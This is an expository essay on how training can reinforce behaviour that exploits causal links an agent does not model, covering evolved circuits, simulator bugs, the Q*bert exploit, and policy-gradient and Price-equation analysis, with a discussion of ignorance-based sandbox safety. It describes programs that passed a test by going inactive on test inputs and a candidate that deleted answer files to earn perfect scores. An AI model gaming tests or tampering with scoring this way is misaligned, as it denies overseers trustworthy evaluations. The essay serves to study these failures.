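# Training selection of behaviour that exploits causal links an agent does not represent

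## What it means to exploit a causal link without representing it

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, in which a program acts, a measuring procedure scores the result, and a training procedure alters the program to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Designers intend behaviour to affect the score in a particular way, so a walking robot should score well because it walks well. But the score is a physical measurement, and behaviour can also raise it through a flaw in a simulator, a nearby machine or the people who supply the data. Training sometimes produces behaviour that relies on one of these unintended routes. For example, a circuit that engineers were evolving into an oscillator instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers, although nothing in the circuit described a radio.

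Such cases bear on safety proposals that rely on ignorance. These proposals assume that an agent cannot act on the world outside its sandbox, the closed computing environment in which it runs, if it knows nothing of that world. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, set out a version of the idea in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), a blog post he presented as preliminary brainstorming. His oracle, a system that only answers questions, would build a detailed predictive model of the world from internet data, but the model would give no special place to the oracle itself or to the consequences of its outputs. Manipulation, deception and self-preservation would then seem "completely out of the question".

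To bring about an outside effect on purpose, a system needs to know what it is doing and how that affects the outside world. Byrnes's oracle knows a great deal about the world but nothing about its own part in it. An agent in a sandbox may know its own actions well without knowing that a world exists outside the sandbox. Neither system can therefore work out that a particular action of its own causes a particular effect outside.

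Some critics doubt that anyone could keep a system ignorant of its own effects on the world. One reader of Byrnes's post *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* replied that a system predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world, so training may well produce that knowledge, and nobody knows how to prevent it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) similarly argues that an oracle blind to its own impact would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default. Both the reader and the paper accept that real ignorance would help a great deal. Another reader of the post disputed this, pointing out that evolution has no knowledge of itself but still produces things that preserve themselves and acquire resources.

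This seems right, and it shows that the claim doesn't distinguish between two ways an agent can arrive at an exploit. An agent can plan one by predicting that an action will raise the score through some outside link, and taking the action for that reason. Or the agent can act for no particular reason and happen to raise the score, and training can then make the behaviour more common. An agent that doesn't know about the link can't plan to exploit it, but training can still reinforce the behaviour, because reinforcement doesn't require the agent to know why the score rose.

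A defender of the claim can accept this and make a weaker claim instead. Reinforcement only keeps behaviour that has already occurred, and a scheme with many steps, such as taking over a building's power supply, will almost never occur by accident. This is a fair point about schemes that are rewarded only at the last step. It is much weaker when each small step raises the score a little, which is how evolution produces complicated organs. What blind reinforcement can produce is therefore a matter of degree, and experiments are needed to find the limits.

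### Policies, rewards and models

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by scoring their actions. At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, the environment changes, and a number called the reward records how well things went. An episode is one run from a starting state to a reset. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that determines the agent's actions from what it has observed. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) describe how the environment changes with a transition function, P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. They define a world model as any approximation of that function with bounded error.

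A selection process is any procedure that keeps or strengthens policies according to their measured score. Gradient descent nudges a network's numerical weights in the direction that improves the score. Evolutionary search copies programs, varies the copies at random and keeps the better ones. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) give the example of a legged robot scored on how far it walks before it falls, where the procedure breeds together the controllers that went furthest. They note that evolution lacks foresight, yet they collected enough stories of evolving programs that exploited unknown bugs in software or hardware to put them in a separate category. The experimenters had not known about the bugs, so they could hardly have built that knowledge into the programs.

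Researchers also divide learning methods into model-based and model-free. A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting their results with a model, which *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes as an internal simulator for rehearsing future interactions. A model-free agent learns from past rewards which actions to take, and has no separate component that predicts their results.

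A model-free agent may still contain a model, because "model-free" describes how the agent learns and leaves open what the trained network contains. Training can produce a predictor inside the network if having one would raise the score. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point to model-free navigation agents in which other researchers found something like internal maps, and Richens and colleagues cite growing evidence of implicit world models and even planning in such agents. To tell whether an agent exploits a causal link without representing it, one therefore has to examine the trained policy as well as the algorithm that produced it.

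### The timer example

Suppose a program on a sealed machine sorts lists of numbers by one of two methods, A and B, which give the same output and each take exactly ten seconds. A second computer outside times each run and sets the score at ten divided by the seconds on its clock. The two machines share a power supply, and method B happens to draw current in a pattern that slows the outside clock. The clock reads 10 seconds for a run with A, which scores 1.0, and about 8.3 seconds for a run with B, which scores 1.2. The program's only inputs are the lists, so it never observes the clock or the score.

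Suppose a selection process acts on many copies of the program, half of which use A and half B, and each copy reproduces in proportion to its score. Every round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 1.2, so B accounts for about 86% of the copies after ten rounds and about 99% after 25. The population now exploits the clock, although no copy has ever received any information about it.

A variation on the example suggests that the surviving programs have no tacit knowledge of the clock. If the outside computer had its own power supply, so that its clock was accurate, and method B really did finish in 8.3 seconds, every score would be the same as before. Given the same random choices, the selection process would make the same changes and end with the same programs, with identical weights, so nothing inside them indicates whether the clock was slow or the method was fast.

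The causal links that exist, the links that affect training and the links that the policy represents are three different sets. In the example, method B slows the clock, warms the room and wears out the memory chips, but not all of these links affect training. Warming the room has no effect on the score, so training does not select on it. The clock link would not affect training either if every copy used A, since there would be no difference in score to select on, or if the slowdown began an hour after the timing ended. As the example is set up, the clock link does affect training, but the policy does not represent it. Researchers use causal graphs to define formally whether a decision problem rewards influence over the clock, which is a separate question from whether the agent encodes that influence. A policy can also represent links that its own training never rewarded. For example, a language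 model may have read about power supplies and faulty clocks without ever having gained a point from one.

An agent that plans can exploit a link without representing it, too. A model-based version of the program might learn from recorded scores that B yields 1.2 and A yields 1.0, then predict the score for each, compare them and pick B. Its internal model would contain the fact that B scores higher but nothing about a clock, so the program would exploit the clock by planning while representing it no more than the evolved copies did.

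### Three tests for representation

In a reasonably strict sense, an agent that represents a dependency has an internal state that encodes the link, and uses that state to choose actions, so that changing the state changes the choice. Researchers can check each part, but they developed most of their methods for simpler targets. Li and colleagues, for example, limit their definition to whether a network represents the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. The timer case involves the effect of an action, so it requires more than a representation of the current state.

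An experimenter can test whether a network represents a causal link by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, to decode the link from the network's recorded internal activity. According to Li and colleagues, the probe must be simple, because a sufficiently elaborate one could compute the answer itself. It must also fail on the raw input, since otherwise its success would not show that the network had learned anything beyond what was already in its data.

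Probes pick up anything correlated with the target. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) notes that a probe for grammatical category may be detecting which word is present and getting the category as a by-product. The timer program would fool a probe in the same way. The clock runs slow exactly when the program uses B, so a probe could predict the clock's state with perfect accuracy from any trace of "now running B". Even when a probe detects a real representation of the target, that representation may have no causal role. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that probing measures whether information is available, which doesn't establish that the network uses it. Li and colleagues point out that a network's internal state may have two parts, with a good model of the world in one and later layers reading only the other.

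Failure to decode a property is also weak evidence that a network does not represent it, because a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly. A more complex probe, however, may infer features that the network never uses. Researchers often take poor probe performance to mean that a property is absent or unusable, as Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), notes.

One test is to edit the candidate state inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes. In the classic demonstration, which Li and colleagues retell, a network predicted the next character of product reviews, and one of its neurons tracked the mood of the review. Experimenters could make the network write negative or positive text by fixing that neuron at different values.

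The effect on behaviour also has to fit the state's supposed content. Flipping the state that makes the timer program prefer B would switch the program to A whether or not that state had anything to do with clocks. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the requirement with a map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map to navigate exploits its information about the streets, but someone who uses it to mop up milk does not. For the timer program, the fitting edit would change "B slows the clock" to "B speeds up the clock" and leave everything else alone, whereas the evolved copies have no such state to edit.

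Edits can also mislead in both directions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that an edit may affect several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the network does not normally use. They also observe that networks often store information redundantly, so an edit to one copy may leave the behaviour unchanged and wrongly suggest that the state played no part. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if researchers may use arbitrarily complex mappings between a network's states and the steps of a proposed algorithm, then under mild conditions they can align any algorithm with any network. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for untrained networks with random weights. A successful intervention is therefore informative only if the experimenter has limited the complexity of the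 mapping in advance, and there is no agreed rule for how strict that limit should be.

**Does the behaviour adapt when the link changes?** Engineers could cut the clock link by giving the outside computer its own power supply, or reverse it so that B speeds the clock up and scores below 1.0. An agent that represents the link should stop favouring B once it learns of the change, whereas the evolved copies will keep favouring it.

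The condition "and learns of the change" matters because the sealed program receives only lists of numbers. Even a program with an excellent model of the clock would go on using B after the wiring changed. Persistence is evidence of ignorance only if the experimenter gives the agent a sign of the change that it can interpret.

Adapting to the rewiring does not prove that an agent represents the causal link either. If training continues after the rewiring, selection alone will move the population back towards A, so the experimenter has to freeze the weights. A frozen network with memory may still try both methods and settle on whichever scores better, if it can see its scores. It may also follow a rule such as "when the warning light is on, use A", if the light came on during training. Neither requires a model of the clock. The best defence is to test changes that training never included.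 Yetman describes a well-known test of this kind on a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its developers retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, where a look-up table should have failed. Yetman takes this as strong evidence against the look-up table, but warns that such tests do not by themselves establish representation.

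### Weaker definitions

The tests are demanding, and many uses of "represent" and "model" are not. Some of them reverse the verdict on the timer program.

Yetman counts a state R as carrying information about a feature z when the two share mutual information, I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0, where H measures uncertainty. Suppose half of many training runs use a shared power supply and half use separate ones. With a shared supply, the program ends up preferring B. With separate supplies, nothing favours either method, so it settles on B about half the time. Finding that a program prefers B therefore raises the probability of a shared supply from one half to two thirds. The preference carries information about the wiring, and if carrying information were sufficient for representation, the program would represent the wiring.

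Yetman asks for more: the system must be able to exploit the information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The preference for B does not meet these conditions, because it stays put when the wiring changes. (Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient and does not insist that they are necessary, so failing them does not quite prove that representation is absent.)

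A still weaker definition comes from control theory. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that successfully controls a system must be a model of that system. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version that covers every successful regulator. Let x be the agent's state and y the environment's, and suppose that the pair always stays within some set R of acceptable combinations. An observer can then say that the agent in state x "believes" the environment is in one of the states y for which (x, y) belongs to R, and these attributed beliefs will always update consistently. The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state. Its "belief" therefore never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They also insist that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the system.

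By this standard, the timer program has a model of the clock, much as the doorstop has a model of the door. The claim that an agent ignorant of a causal link will not exploit it would then have no counterexamples, because any agent that reliably exploited a link would count as having a model of it. The claim would also be useless as a safety argument, because showing that an agent was ignorant of a link would first require showing that it did not exploit that link.

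## Evolved circuits and simulator bugs

In the 1990s, engineers at the University of Sussex built real circuits rather like the invented timer program in the last section. They worked on hardware evolution, which applies evolutionary search to electronic circuits. A computer stores each circuit design as a string of numbers, configures a circuit board to match, and measures how well the circuit does its job. Because every design runs as a physical circuit, anything in the laboratory that affects the measurement can affect which designs survive.

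### The evolved radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which takes a known time to discharge through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so Layzell tried to do without them. The circuits had ten transistors plugged into a board of electronic switches, and each design specified which switches to close. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) gives the number of switches as about 1,500.

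Transistors oscillate only under precise electrical conditions, which random designs almost never meet. Layzell's preliminary runs, which rewarded only oscillation, confirmed this. To get the process started, Layzell began to reward the size of the output signal as well, even if the signal was just noise. The score became

fitness = a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the average amplitude, f is the average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, and k is a constant. The second term is largest when the frequency is steady and on target. At 60 Hz or below, the score was a alone, so that hum from the 50 Hz mains supply would not pass for oscillation. The 20 readings came 100 microseconds apart, so the whole measurement took two milliseconds.

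Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators, within 1% of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Other circuits also scored well, but when Layzell examined them with an oscilloscope, they were not oscillating stably. Their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals stayed steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

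A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input with very high impedance, meaning one that draws almost no current from a faint signal. Layzell had supplied neither, but the copper tracks printed on the board acted as the aerial, and they led to an open switch. A real open switch still conducts very slightly, although a circuit diagram shows it as a gap. This one had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms, which made it a suitable input for a radio.

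The evidence for the high-impedance input is good. In many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close to the board, stayed up while the hand remained, and fell if the person was earthed. The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is weaker, because Bird and Layzell write only that this "seems" to be so and report no trial with the PCs switched off.

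Layzell added the reward for amplitude to help oscillators evolve, but it probably also explains how the radios got started. A design that amplified noise slightly more than other designs scored slightly higher, whatever the frequency. The frequency meter responded to signals above 10 millivolts, so once a circuit had amplified a stray radio signal past that level, it could earn credit for frequency too.

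Bird and Layzell say the radio "determined the nature of its relation to, and knowledge of, the world". This is partly right, because the circuit's output did carry information about radio waves in the room. But the circuit had no information about its score, so it could not encode the fact that radio waves raised the score. The example is also limited because the influence ran only from the PCs to the circuit. Selection made the circuit depend on the outside world, which is easier than making a system change the outside world.

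### Circuits that stopped when someone unplugged something

An earlier experiment comes closer to an effect that runs through an outside object. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, tried to evolve a NOT gate, which outputs a high voltage when its input is low and vice versa. A converter connected to a PC measured the output for 100 test inputs, and the score was the total output for low inputs minus the total for high ones. Layzell also attached an oscilloscope for observation.

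Current needs a return path to zero volts. The board had a zero-volt line, but the best evolved gate did not use it. Its only return path ran off the board through the oscilloscope, which had an input resistance of 10 million ohms. The gate worked almost perfectly but failed when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope.

Unplugging a device is a simple way to test whether a circuit depends on it, and two other checks support the result here. Layzell swapped the transistors for others of the same type and got almost identical scores, so the gate did not rely on quirks of the original parts. Bird and Layzell also report that a simulated version worked when it included a resistance in place of the oscilloscope.

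Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. But when Bird and Layzell set up the circuit again from scratch, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed only if they set the board's switches in a different order from the original one. They think the circuit depended on a starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Disconnecting the iron presumably sent a small disturbance through the power supply and upset that condition. Because disconnecting a device can stop a system that doesn't need it, an experimenter testing for dependence should also restart the system with the device absent.

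The hard part of evolving the NOT gate was finding a design that worked at all. After that, each small improvement in voltage earned a higher score. For about 2,000 generations, or up to 100,000 attempts, no design did consistently better than chance. Then one scored slightly above zero, and near-perfect gates appeared about 50 generations later. When Layzell restarted the process several times from generation 2,040, it took about 50 generations each time. The task did not require the oscilloscope, since a later run with more transistors produced a NOT gate that worked without it.

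### A circuit that used more than its wiring

Adrian Thompson, another Sussex researcher, had already evolved a circuit that relied on physical effects missing from its wiring diagram. The circuit in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady five volts for one and zero for the other. It occupied a 10-by-10 corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic cells a computer can reconnect. A clock would have made the task trivial, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any outside components. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves they had to tell apart, and many people thought the task impossible.

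Thompson's first attempts, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 1 from a logical 0, failed. The successful version averaged the output over each half-second tone and rewarded any difference between the averages for the two tones. In the first generation, the best of 50 designs produced a constant five volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input to its output, which was useless in itself. By generation 650, its output stayed high for most of the 1 kHz tone, and by generation 2,800 only brief glitches remained. The last visible errors disappeared around generation 4,100.

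To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and kept every change that did no harm. The working circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, so in the usual digital description of the chip they should have had no effect. Yet fixing one of them severely damaged performance, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggests that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but the experiment did not determine which.

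Whether this counts as an exploit is debatable. The circuit did distinguish the tones, as intended. But it did so partly through physical links that the chip's designers had left out of their description of how the chip works, and selection acted on those links just as it did on the documented ones.

The chip's case stayed within five degrees of 31.2 °C while the circuit evolved, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. When Thompson heated the case to 43.0 °C with a light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped out for a small fraction of the time. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone had brief errors. The circuit's only time reference was the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature. No design had been scored outside the original temperature range, so selection had not acted against these failures.

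Thompson also moved the final population to a different part of the same chip. The best design lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new location, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Continued training can therefore adapt quickly to a change in the environment that is meant to remove an exploit. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) evolved new circuits on this kind of chip and examined how well they work after temperature changes and relocation.

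### Exploits inside simulations

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to evolve anything like the radio in a simulation, because a programmer has to specify in advance which stimuli a simulated sensor can respond to, and evolution can only choose among those options. But programmers often provide options they didn't intend, which keeps training in simulation from being an excellent safeguard. Lehman and colleagues collected many examples of such unintended options.

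In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. He wanted them to swim. The simulator advanced in small time steps using Euler's method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. This works well if little changes within a step, but badly if something moves back and forth very fast. For example, the energy of a weight on a frictionless spring should stay constant, but each step multiplies it by 1 + (ωΔt)², where ω measures how fast the spring oscillates and Δt is the length of the step. Over a hundred steps, the energy grows by about 1% if ωΔt is 0.01, but by a factor of more than 5,000 if ωΔt is 0.3.

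Sims's creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated errors in the simulator's numerical integration drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. An exploit like this can develop gradually, because slightly faster twitching gives slightly more free energy and therefore a slightly better score. A creature needs no information about numerical integration to benefit from these errors.

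Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The population evolved towards robots with only a few cells, and the steps became so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed the robot back up, and repeated pushes made it vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. This closely resembles the timer example, since a robot's body changed the simulator's time step although nothing in the robot represented it. The researchers fixed the problem by raising the minimum body size, increasing the damping on contact with the ground and changing how the simulator calculated its time step.

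Some exploits affected software outside the simulated world. In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that received the board position and could output moves to extremely distant squares. It won many games by choosing such a square early, because the opposing programs tried to expand their stored copy of the board to include it, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit. The network's input was the board position, so it had no information about the opponents' memory that its moves exhausted.

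Another case involved GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. In one experiment, it scored candidate programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring procedure then gave every candidate a perfect score. This is poor evidence that selection favours interfering with the scoring system, because the candidate that deleted the files gained no advantage over the others. A random change could have produced the deletion without any earlier selection for it.

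In a third experiment, selection produced behaviour that looks much more like deception. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. After he made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, the programs evolved to perform speed-raising tasks only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck and copied themselves faster afterwards.

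These programs needed only a rule that linked certain inputs to inactivity, much like the warning-light rule in the timer example. They did not have to encode what the test was for or what happened to programs that failed it, so their inactivity does not show that they were hiding their abilities from an examiner.

### The Q*bert bug

Most of these systems were small, but in *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks with about 1.7 million weights to play Atari games. They used an evolution strategy, which makes many randomly altered copies of a network, plays the game with each, and moves the network's weights towards those of the highest-scoring copies. The networks chose their actions based on recent images of the screen.

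In Q*bert, a character hops between platforms to complete a level. One trained network completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, the game did not advance to the second level, and the score rose quickly to nearly a million points by the time limit. Lehman and colleagues put the previous record at about 24,000 and note that the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

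The exploit was unreliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested the same network in 30 games, each starting with a random delay of up to 30 idle moves, and 22 of the games ended with low scores. The average was 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050, consistent with eight games near a million points and 22 low scores. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. Three further runs with a different evolution strategy did no better than 12,775.

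This fragility is weak evidence that the network did not represent what triggered the bug. A player who understood the trigger could presumably adjust to a slightly different opening, whereas a network that had only learned a lucky routine would often miss it. But the network might have encoded the trigger and lacked the skill to reach it from some positions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaved as it did, so they had no description of the trigger to look for inside the network.

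The same algorithm did badly on Seaquest, a submarine game in which the player has to come up for air. The trained networks dived to the bottom, fired left and right, and soon died from lack of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think this strategy was easy to find and hard to leave because it scored so much better than random play. The algorithm found a million-point bug in Q*bert that the game's makers did not know about, but it did not learn to surface for oxygen in Seaquest. How impressive an exploit looks to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for selection to reach. Whether small changes to the current behaviour lead to higher scores seems to matter more. In Q*bert, a network earned ordinary points throughout the first level, and the bug lay just beyond it.

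### What the anecdotes leave open

The oscilloscope circuit is a well-documented case, and one such case is enough to refute the claim that a system must represent a causal link to exploit it. It is much harder to say how common these exploits are. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on research mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Bird and Layzell give the number of runs that produced true oscillators but not the number that produced radios. The Q*bert study reports an exploit in one of three runs, but three runs of a single game are too few to support an estimate.

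Selective reporting also biases the record in both directions. A call for surprising stories attracts the most striking ones, which makes exploits look more frequent and ingenious than they are. But Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix a bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result, so many exploits go unreported. Others must have gone unnoticed because the behaviour looked normal. It isn't clear which of these effects is larger.

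Details also change in the retelling. Layzell wrote that Thompson's circuit "failed to work" on another area of the chip, but Thompson reported a loss of only about 7%. Two papers also differ on a second Q*bert trick, in which the character lures an enemy into jumping off the platforms after it. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the character loses a life each time but earns enough points to win it back. Lehman and colleagues attribute the trick to a bug that stops the game from counting the death. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so the later version may be a correction. The difference matters because, on the first account, the network was playing within the rules.

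The most important limitation is that most of these systems were too simple to represent much. A circuit with two transistors, for example, predictably had no model of an oscilloscope. Such cases establish that selection can produce an exploit without a model when the exploit is simple and the score rewards progress towards it. They do not show whether a system capable of modelling its surroundings would exploit a link before modelling it, or whether longer schemes, with several steps that earn nothing, are possible without a model. The Q*bert network was large enough to make the question interesting, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues studied its play and scores, which alone cannot settle what it represented.

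## How a training update credits effects that nobody modelled

The oscilloscope circuit came from evolutionary search, which only has to compare the scores of competing designs. Gradient descent instead calculates which change to a policy's weights would raise the score. Policy gradients, a large family of reinforcement learning methods, can do this without a description of how actions lead to scores.

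### The policy gradient

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented the basic method under the name REINFORCE and suggested describing it as "non-model-based". OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of an online tutorial, derives it in a few steps.

Let θ be the policy's weights and π_θ(a | s) the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. A trajectory τ is the complete record of one episode, and R(τ) is its total reward. Training aims to raise the average reward J(θ), which is the sum of P(τ | θ) · R(τ) over all possible trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is

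P(τ | θ) = ρ₀(s₀) · ∏ π_θ(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where ρ₀(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and the product runs over every step t. The last factor is the transition function, which for the timer program would include the shared power supply and the slow clock.

The next step is to differentiate with respect to θ. Because the derivative of log x is 1/x, the gradient ∇P(τ | θ) equals P(τ | θ) · ∇ log P(τ | θ). Substituting this turns the gradient of J into an average over trajectories:

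∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log P(τ | θ) ]

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(τ | θ) = log ρ₀(s₀) + Σ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ log P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The starting state and the transition function do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero. That leaves

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

A training program can estimate this by running the policy for several episodes, recording the actions and rewards, and averaging. It needs the policy's action probabilities and the score, but no information about the environment's dynamics.

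The formula no longer contains the transition function, but R(τ) still reflects its effects. If an action slows a clock and the slow clock raises the score, R(τ) includes the increase, and the update makes the action more probable. The formula uses only the total, so a point gained by slowing the clock counts the same as a point gained by better sorting.

An action cannot affect rewards that came before it. OpenAI shows that those earlier rewards contribute nothing to the update on average and only add noise, so most implementations credit each action with later rewards alone. The credit window is the period over which later rewards count, and in REINFORCE it usually runs to the end of the episode. If designers count only the immediate reward, an action gets no credit for an effect that takes ten steps to change the score. An outer loop such as population-based training, which copies the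 most successful of several learners, can restore that credit.

Rewards inside the window that are unrelated to the action also average out, but they slow learning. If random disturbances gave the timer program's scores a standard deviation of 1, it would take about 200 runs of each method to estimate the 0.2-point gap with a standard error of 0.1. A weak exploit can therefore be hard to distinguish from noise for a long time.

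The policy gradient formula assumes that the weights θ influence the score only through the actions, so it misses any direct effect of θ on the score. If running a network with certain weights drew more current whatever action it chose, and that current affected the score, the formula would leave this effect out. Evolutionary search would still capture it, because it scores the whole program.

### The timer example in numbers

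Suppose a single timer program picks method B with probability p and method A otherwise, where p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its average score is 1.2p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 + 0.2p. The slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), so the expected gradient is 0.2p(1 − p).

Williams gives an update rule for this case that uses one run at a time. With a learning rate of 1, the rule adds r(y − p) to θ, where r is the score and y is 1 for B and 0 for A. A run with B has probability p and adds 1.2(1 − p), while a run with A has probability 1 − p and subtracts p. The average change is 1.2p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = 0.2p(1 − p), the same as before.

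If p starts at 0.01, it takes about 540 expected updates to reach 0.5, and if it starts at 0.001, it takes about 5,060. The process is almost ten times slower when B starts out ten times rarer, because the program produces evidence about B only when it tries B.

Actual updates vary widely around their expected value. At p = 0.01, 99 runs with A together lower θ by about 0.99, and one run with B raises it by about 1.19. Until the program tries B, it keeps drifting towards A, which makes B rarer still. There is about a 9% chance that the program will not try B in its first 1,000 runs, compared with about 1 in 23,000 if p had stayed at 0.01. Subtracting a baseline of 1.0 from every score removes this drift. Runs with A then leave θ unchanged, each run with B adds about 0.2, and the average update stays the same. Williams notes that a closely related rule, which adjusts p directly, always settles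 on one action eventually, with some chance that it is the worse one. So a policy gradient pushes towards an exploit on average, but an individual training run may still fail to learn it.

### The Price equation

The evolutionary counterpart is an equation that George Price published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Let z be the value of some trait in each parent, w the parent's reproductive success relative to the average, and Δz the difference between the offspring's trait and the parent's. The average trait then changes by

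Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

The covariance measures the contribution of selection. The second term covers changes that occur during transmission, such as mutations that push the trait in a particular direction.

For the population of timer programs, let z be 1 for copies that use B and 0 for copies that use A. Copying is exact, so Δz is zero. If half the copies use B, the average score is 1.1, and w is 1.2/1.1 for B and 1.0/1.1 for A. The covariance of w and z is about 0.045, so B's share rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round. For any share p, the covariance is 0.2p(1 − p)/(1 + 0.2p), which is the policy gradient divided by the average score.

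Frank (2025) argues in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that this resemblance is general. The covariance equals the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait, and Frank finds a slope multiplied by a scaling factor in gradient descent, Newton's method and many other algorithms. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) notes that some policy gradients have the same form as the standard equations for natural selection.

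The scaling factor matters a good deal for rare behaviour. Selection changes p by roughly 0.2p(1 − p), whereas the policy gradient changes θ by that amount, which moves p much less when p is small. The evolving population therefore gets from 1% B to 50% in about 25 rounds, while the policy gradient needs 540 updates. But a population needs at least 100 copies for 1% of them to use B, so 25 rounds take at least 2,500 runs, and it isn't obvious that evolution takes less computation.

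Selection increases any heritable trait that goes along with a higher measured score, and the Price equation has no term for why the score is higher. Critics have called the equation empty. Gardner reports that van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer's joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponents. Gardner concedes that the equation cannot be used alone to make predictions but defends it as a definition of selection, which is enough here.

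For the same reason, the equation can't distinguish causes from coincidences. Frank (2026) stresses in *Causal attribution by the chain rule* that such decompositions only describe change until someone adds causal assumptions. If every copy that used B also contained a useless line of code, that line would spread too. Policy gradients are less prone to crediting coincidences because the policy chooses its actions partly at random, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments at random.

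Selection can also miss a real effect if all the competitors share it. Suppose all the timer programs ran at once and shared one clock. A program using B would slow the clock for everyone, and all the scores would rise equally, so the covariance would be zero. A policy gradient that used the average score of the same batch as its baseline would also miss the effect.

### Exploits that take many steps

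If no copy ever used B, p(1 − p) would be zero and neither method would learn anything about B. The main obstacle to learning an exploit with many steps is that a copy must first carry it out by chance.

Suppose an exploit requires k correct choices in a row, each from four actions, and the score does not change until the last one. A policy that chooses at random succeeds once every 4^k tries on average. That is 4,096 tries for k = 6 and about 10^12 for k = 20, or about 35 years at a thousand tries per second. Researchers use tasks like this to test exploration. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a "combination lock" in which a learner that does not adapt its exploration needs on the order of 2^H episodes for a sequence of H steps.

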